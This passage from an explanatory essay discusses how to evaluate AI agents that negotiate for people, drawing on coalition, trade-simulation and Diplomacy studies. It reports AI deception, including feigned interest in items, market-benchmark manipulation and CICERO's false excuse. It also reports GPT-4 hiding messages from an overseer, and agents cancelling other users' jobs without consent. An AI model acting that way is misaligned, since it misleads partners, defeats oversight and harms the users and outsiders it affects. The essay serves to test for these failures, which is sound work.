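The members split this value equally. One of the GPT-4 agents had scores of 0.68, 0.73 and 0.76, averaging 0.72, so working alone was worth 0.72 − 0.15 = 0.57 to it. Even a pair that combined the best scores among all six agents, which average 0.76, would be worth only 0.76 − 0.37 = 0.39, or about 0.20 each. Each member's share would be even smaller in a larger group. By the paper's own formula, every agent should have left its group. The 73.2% therefore measures how often the agents' stated preferences stabilized, and is poor evidence that they chose well. The groups did answer more questions correctly with the structured method (81%, compared with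 72% for the plain question), a benefit the formula evidently doesn't capture.

The experiment used models from 2024. Newer ones may be more consistent, as Guo and colleagues expect, but they have not tested this.

### Agreements that deliver little

An agreement can be worth less than it seemed even if everybody keeps it. In *TradeWar*, a simulation by Kong, Yang and Hou (2026), six countries negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's trade once a year for five years. A program turns signed deals into binding terms, rejects impossible ones and works out how much trade takes place. If an exporter can produce 100 units but has promised 80 to one country and 70 to another, with equal priority, the two countries receive about 53 and 47. Deals also affect countries that had no part in them. If an importer gives a new supplier 30% of its market, the shares of its two existing suppliers fall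 from 60% and 40% to 42% and 28%.

Kong and colleagues ran about 500 simulations, in each of which one kind of agent controlled three countries and another kind controlled the rest. All the language-model agents used GPT-4o-mini. An index combining growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and supply measured the results:

| Agent | Proposals accepted | Final economic index |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 15% | 38.4 |
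| Hand-written rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| Language model with step-by-step reasoning | 75% | 57.1 |
| The same, with a memory of the current simulation | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 |

The researchers conclude that the rate of agreement is a poor guide to the value of the agreements. Their table only partly supports this. The two measures rank the five agents in the same order, but the rate does not show the size of the differences in value. TACTIC reached agreement only slightly more often than the agent with a memory but scored almost nine points more.

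TACTIC brings back some of the structure that general-purpose agents lack. It writes a plan with a product, a main demand, the largest concession it will make and a fallback. Its messages have to fit this plan, much as CICERO's had to fit its intents, and ordinary code checks each deal before the agent signs it. The agent also records the results of earlier deals. Over 20 consecutive simulations its score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version with no memory between simulations reached only 65.2. Kong and colleagues designed the agent and the test together, so its advantage may be smaller on other tests.

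### Shares and bargaining power

Good bargainers also have to know when to concede. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B divide disks on a board with a human partner, without exchanging messages. Each player assigns every disk to itself or to the other player. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. The human choices were recorded in an earlier experiment with students.

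With the basic prompt, GPT-oss-120B averaged 28.5 points and its human partners 32.0. A prompt to be greedy lowered both averages, to 27.3 and 31.5. The greedy prompt cut the smaller GPT-oss-20B's own average from 28.5 to 25.3. Aggressive bargaining helped agents in the conquest game because their opponents could concede. The recorded players couldn't respond, so the extra demands mostly led to penalties.

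These studies don't show whether language models divide gains according to bargaining power, as DeepMind's trained agents roughly did in 2020. Guo and colleagues used a formula that fixed equal shares. Ali's representatives had one vote each, so their Shapley values were equal under both majority rule and unanimity, but they could choose only among ready-made plans. Under majority rule, the proposer and one partner gained at the third party's expense, the kind of result Baron and Ferejohn's theory predicts. Under unanimity, the proposer usually wasted its advantage by making an offer that could not pass.

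*Shapley-Coop* (2025) instead makes the Shapley value part of the procedure. Its agents estimate how much each contributes to the joint result, then bargain over compensation on that basis. If their shares match the Shapley values, that reflects the procedure and is not evidence of how they would bargain without it.

A more direct test would put language models into DeepMind's game with weights of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and let them divide the seven units themselves. The five players can be ordered in only 120 ways, so a capable model could calculate the Shapley values and propose them. The experimenters would therefore also need to vary who makes the offers, because the Shapley value does not depend on that.

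## What to check before an agent negotiates for people

A company choosing an agent to negotiate with its suppliers needs to test it for particular failures rather than rely on its win rate in a game. A win rate measures one player's success, and much of what can go wrong in a real negotiation happens to somebody else.

### Harm to people outside the deal

Suppose haulage firms A, B and C share a loading dock, and each earns €30,000 a month. The agents for A and B then agree to reserve all the morning slots for their two firms.

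| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | €30,000 | €30,000 | €30,000 | €90,000 |
| A and B reserve the morning slots | €36,000 | €36,000 | €10,000 | €82,000 |
| C pays A and B €8,000 each to leave the slots open | €38,000 | €38,000 | €14,000 | €90,000 |

A and B gain €12,000 between them from the deal, and C loses €20,000. Both agents would get a perfect score on a test that counted agreements, kept promises or the members' gains. The characteristic function can't represent C's loss either, because it assigns C a single value for working alone, whereas C earns €30,000 or €10,000 depending on what the other two do.

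All three firms prefer the last row to the second, so C's payment seems to benefit everyone if the second row is the baseline. Compared with the first row, C has lost more than half its income and is paying the others not to harm it. A tester therefore has to decide before the talks which outcome counts as "no deal".

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues proposed research on helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They warned that skill at cooperating benefits the agents that cooperate but may harm those they exclude, as when bidders at an auction collude. An agent that cooperates well is therefore not necessarily safe.

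In DeepMind's Diplomacy experiments, too, deals among six negotiators lowered the score of the seventh player, who did not negotiate, by far more than they raised each negotiator's. Deals hurt outsiders more often in Diplomacy than in real life, because the game's scores have a fixed total and real trade can create value without hurting anyone. But every Diplomacy player can fight back, while a firm's customers may not know about the deal.

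Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that in 2017, German petrol stations began to adopt programs that adjusted their prices. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations and by 9% across all markets with some competition. Hammond and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the programs had learned to collude. The programs set prices and did not negotiate, so the case also suggests that customers can lose out even without an explicit agreement between sellers.

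To look for this kind of harm, a tester can run the same market with and without the agents' deals and record the results for everyone affected, including people who have no agent. Reading the agents' messages isn't enough, because a model can hide other messages in them. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues cite, GPT-4 hid messages in ordinary text and got them past an overseer 26% of the time. GPT-4 is an old model, and the more capable models in that experiment were better at hiding messages.

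### Whether better bargaining prevents conflict

Dafoe, Bachrach and four other researchers argued for cooperative AI in Nature in 2021. According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), the six researchers thought cooperative skill was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, and that systems without that skill could damage relationships between people.

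Better bargaining could save both sides of a lawsuit money. If a claimant has an even chance of winning €100,000 and a trial would cost each side €10,000, the claimant can expect to gain €40,000 from the trial and the defendant can expect to lose €60,000. Any settlement between those amounts is better for both than a trial, which would waste €20,000. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI systems could help by searching more possible settlements, monitoring agreements or acting as mediators.

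Some negotiations fail even when both sides reason perfectly. Suppose a seller's minimum price is equally likely to be €80 or €110, and the buyer doesn't know which. The item is worth €120 to the buyer, who can make one offer. An offer of €110 always succeeds and gains the buyer €10. An offer of €80 gains €40 but succeeds only half the time, for an average gain of €20. The buyer therefore offers €80, and half the time there is no sale, although a price between €110 and €120 would have suited both. The seller can't solve this by claiming a minimum of €110, since a seller with a minimum of €80 would say the same. Hammond and colleagues conclude that general advances in AI may not remove such failures, because they come from the parties' incentives.

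Bargaining skill can also be used to coerce people. Dafoe and colleagues point out that an agent that understands what a partner needs can also see where the partner is weak, and that an agent able to make believable promises can also make believable threats. If A and B can commit to reserving the morning slots unless C pays, they can demand the €16,000 without disrupting C's business.

Dafoe and colleagues still expect large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill to do more good than harm. They argue that if everybody gets better at coercion, the improvements mostly cancel out, while improvements in cooperation add up. They also argue that, historically, larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than small parasitic ones.

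The argument about cancelling assumes that everyone improves together. If A and B have skilled agents and C has none, C cannot counter their threats. The argument therefore supports giving many people access to good negotiating agents, but offers little reassurance about an agent that only the stronger side can afford. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that some tools may favour cooperation over coercion. For example, a contract needs both sides' consent, while one side can make a threat alone.

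A tester can check for coercion by giving the agent a way to profit from a threat and varying the strength of its partner. If weak partners regularly end up worse off than they would have been without talks, the agent is probably exploiting them.

### Manipulation and the choice of reward

Bakhtin and colleagues warned that a conversational agent may learn to nudge its partner towards an objective. They noted that their method of controlling CICERO's messages could help a program teach somebody a new skill or cheat somebody out of money. CICERO's intents contained only moves in a board game, which limited the harm it could do. The researchers called for more research, before anyone used such technology outside games, on detecting machine-written text and on requiring bots to identify themselves.

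An agent can also learn to manipulate people without anyone intending it. *AI Deception* describes an earlier negotiating program from Meta that learned to show interest in items it had no use for, so that it could later give them up as a concession. For example, if the program needs a book but not a hat, it can ask for both and then "give up" the hat in return for the book. Its developers had not designed it to deceive, and it learned the trick by pursuing its goals in the negotiation.

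This finding probably applies to business, where a company may also reward an agent only for the price it obtains. Hammond and colleagues cite a simulated financial market in which an agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a benchmark, misleading others about market conditions. Many current agents receive written instructions instead of special training, but these can have similar effects. In the conquest game described earlier, a short prompt made deception far more common.

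Every simple measure of success leaves something out:

| What the agent is rewarded for | What it may learn to do |
|---|---|
| Number of deals | Accept bad terms |
| Its user's gain | Mislead partners or harm outsiders |
| Share of promises kept | Make only vague or easy promises |
| No false statements | Stay silent when the truth would hurt its position |

The last row matters because CICERO often stopped writing to players it was about to attack. An agent should have to correct a false belief that its own earlier message created. This is more workable than requiring it to reveal everything, since a negotiator has good reason to keep its lowest price private. If the agent has promised delivery on Monday and learns that the goods won't arrive, it should tell the buyer, even if the buyer might go elsewhere.

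A tester can give the agent known preferences and compare them with what it tells its partners. The tester can also change the facts after the agent makes a statement and see whether it corrects the statement. To check for misuse, the tester can instruct the agent to sell something its user doesn't own and see whether it refuses.

### Taking advantage of an honest agent

An agent known to be honest may attract dishonest partners. People lied to CICERO more often than to each other, and DeepMind's contract-breaking agents did better than those that always kept their contracts.

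Honesty can lose money even if the partner never lies. Suppose the same seller's item is now worth €150 to the buyer. If the buyer doesn't know the seller's minimum, an offer of €110 gains €40 every time, while an offer of €80 gains €70 half the time, or €35 on average. So the buyer offers €110, which is €30 more than the minimum of a seller who would accept €80. If that seller's agent truthfully reveals its minimum whenever a buyer asks, the buyer offers €80 and the seller loses the extra €30.

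The agent can avoid this without lying by declining to answer, but it has to decline every time. If it reveals a minimum of €110 and refuses to discuss a minimum of €80, buyers will learn that a refusal means €80.

Games probably exaggerate the danger of lies. Diplomacy players expect to be deceived and lose little when a game ends badly, while a supplier who lies may face a lawsuit or lose a customer. Bachrach and Kramár reported that punishing broken promises helps keep agents honest, but punishment is less useful to someone buying once from a stranger. That buyer needs other protection, such as payment on delivery.

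A tester can pay people to negotiate with the agent, tell only half of them that it never lies, and compare the user's results between the two halves. If the user does worse with the informed half, the difference shows how much the agent's reputation for honesty hurts the user. Some participants should also invent past agreements, like the false message about Belgium in the earlier example.

### Telling people that they are dealing with a program

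Meta told the players in CICERO's league about the program only after the games, because it wanted them to treat CICERO like any other player. Critics can reply that this was too late, because the players had already spent hours confiding in and bargaining with a program they took for a person. Meta could also have told players that each game contained one program without saying which player it was, as in the tournament with Diplodocus. That design is more respectful of the players, but it can't show how people treat a partner they have no reason to suspect. Concealment was defensible for a low-stakes study of that question, but CICERO's league score is poor evidence of how well an agent would do after telling people what it is, which it would now have to do in much of its commercial use in Europe.

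Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of interactive AI systems to inform people that they are dealing with AI (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). The guidelines themselves (European Commission, 2026) apply this rule to agents that negotiate or conclude contracts. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting.

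The duty applies to providers that offer systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Feleppa (2026), in *AI Act, scattano gli obblighi di trasparenza*, puts the maximum fine at €15 million. The EU has delayed penalties under its rules for high-risk AI, but Fadilpašić (2026), in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*, notes that the disclosure rules took effect anyway.

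The guidelines give several details that matter for a negotiating agent:

- The notice must come no later than the first interaction. One clear notice is usually enough, but riskier settings such as insurance or financial advice are likely to need reminders.
- A line in the terms and conditions doesn't count, nor does a general statement that a website uses AI.
- The agent must disclose what it is if somebody asks, or if the person seems likely to be confused about it.
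- Providers don't have to give notice if it is obvious that the system is AI, but only where an average person would have almost no doubt.
- The duty doesn't cover exchanges between agents whose output is not meant to reach a person.

Under these rules, a general notice like the one on the Diplomacy website would not be enough for a commercial agent, and CICERO's excuse about being on the phone with its girlfriend would clearly be a breach. The league might have been exempt, because the Act excludes systems developed and used only for scientific research. The guidelines give the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI system from a human in conversation. The separate exemption for product development doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so it wouldn't apply to a company that tries out its purchasing agent on real suppliers before launch.

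This rule exempts exchanges between agents, so it would let A's and B's agents divide up the loading dock without notifying anyone. Disclosure also doesn't make an agent honest or its terms fair. The think tank interface calls disclosure necessary but not sufficient for trust.

Testers should ask the agent whether it is human at several points in a conversation, including after an interruption that it has to explain. They should also measure its bargaining results when partners have been told it is an AI, since knowing this may make them more suspicious or more willing to lie.

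### Who answers for a broken promise

An agent has no money of its own to compensate a disappointed partner. Hammond and colleagues say that the law on contracts made by AI agents, and on who is accountable for harm the agents cause, is still underdeveloped. Under the EU's disclosure rule, a partner learns whom the agent represents, but the rule doesn't settle whether the person represented must honour a promise the agent had no permission to make.

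The user and the provider should agree in advance what the agent may promise, which deals need a person's approval, and who pays if the agent exceeds its authority. They also need a record of each promise and of the instructions in force when the agent made it. Without that record, nobody can tell whether the agent lied, the user changed the plan, or a message arrived too late.

Diplomacy provides little guidance on how an agent will treat its promises to people, because the game has no courts to enforce agreements. A more direct test is to let the agent make a promise and then have its user give a conflicting instruction. The agent might keep the promise, tell its partner about the conflict, ask the user what to do, or break the promise without telling its partner. The tester should report results per promise rather than per message.

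### One agent for each person, or one for everybody

Even agents that mean well can produce bad results when each serves a different person. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared groups in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator that served everyone. They used up to five models in 77 scenarios. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 when the separate agents could message each other:

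| Task and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget (value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible) | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code before a deadline (value merged, as a share of the best possible) | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Booking urgent patients into a full clinic (patient seen in time and the displaced patient rebooked) | 84.6% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 44.8% |

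The clinic figures come from cases where information about a patient arrived over several calls. In a fourth task, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator met the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Larger groups often failed because too few agents did anything. As groups sharing the computing budget grew from four users to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores, so a tester who looked only at the group's result would have missed the harm to individual users.

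In the food and travel task, many failures happened because the agent placed the order before reading its messages. It had almost always been sent the request, but had the message in view in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the check, Opus 5 met the request in 73.1% of these cases, compared with 45.5% when they were rerun without it. Putting one agent in charge of placing the order made almost no difference, although a lead agent helped a great deal with the computing budget.

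Better instructions can also help. In the clinic, Opus 5's success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% when all the agents were told to book urgent patients the same day, use information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call. This was higher than the coordinator's 84.3%, but the coordinator had not received the new instructions, so the comparison doesn't show that separate agents are better.

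These results should apply more easily to shared calendars and budgets than results from Diplomacy do, because the tasks resemble ordinary office work. They apply less well to rivals, because the users' requests left room for compromise and the coordinator could read all of them. Competing firms would be unwise to tell a shared agent their lowest prices, so they would probably still need separate agents. Before anyone relies on such agents, a tester should try using more of them, delay some of their messages, and record the result for each user as well as the total.
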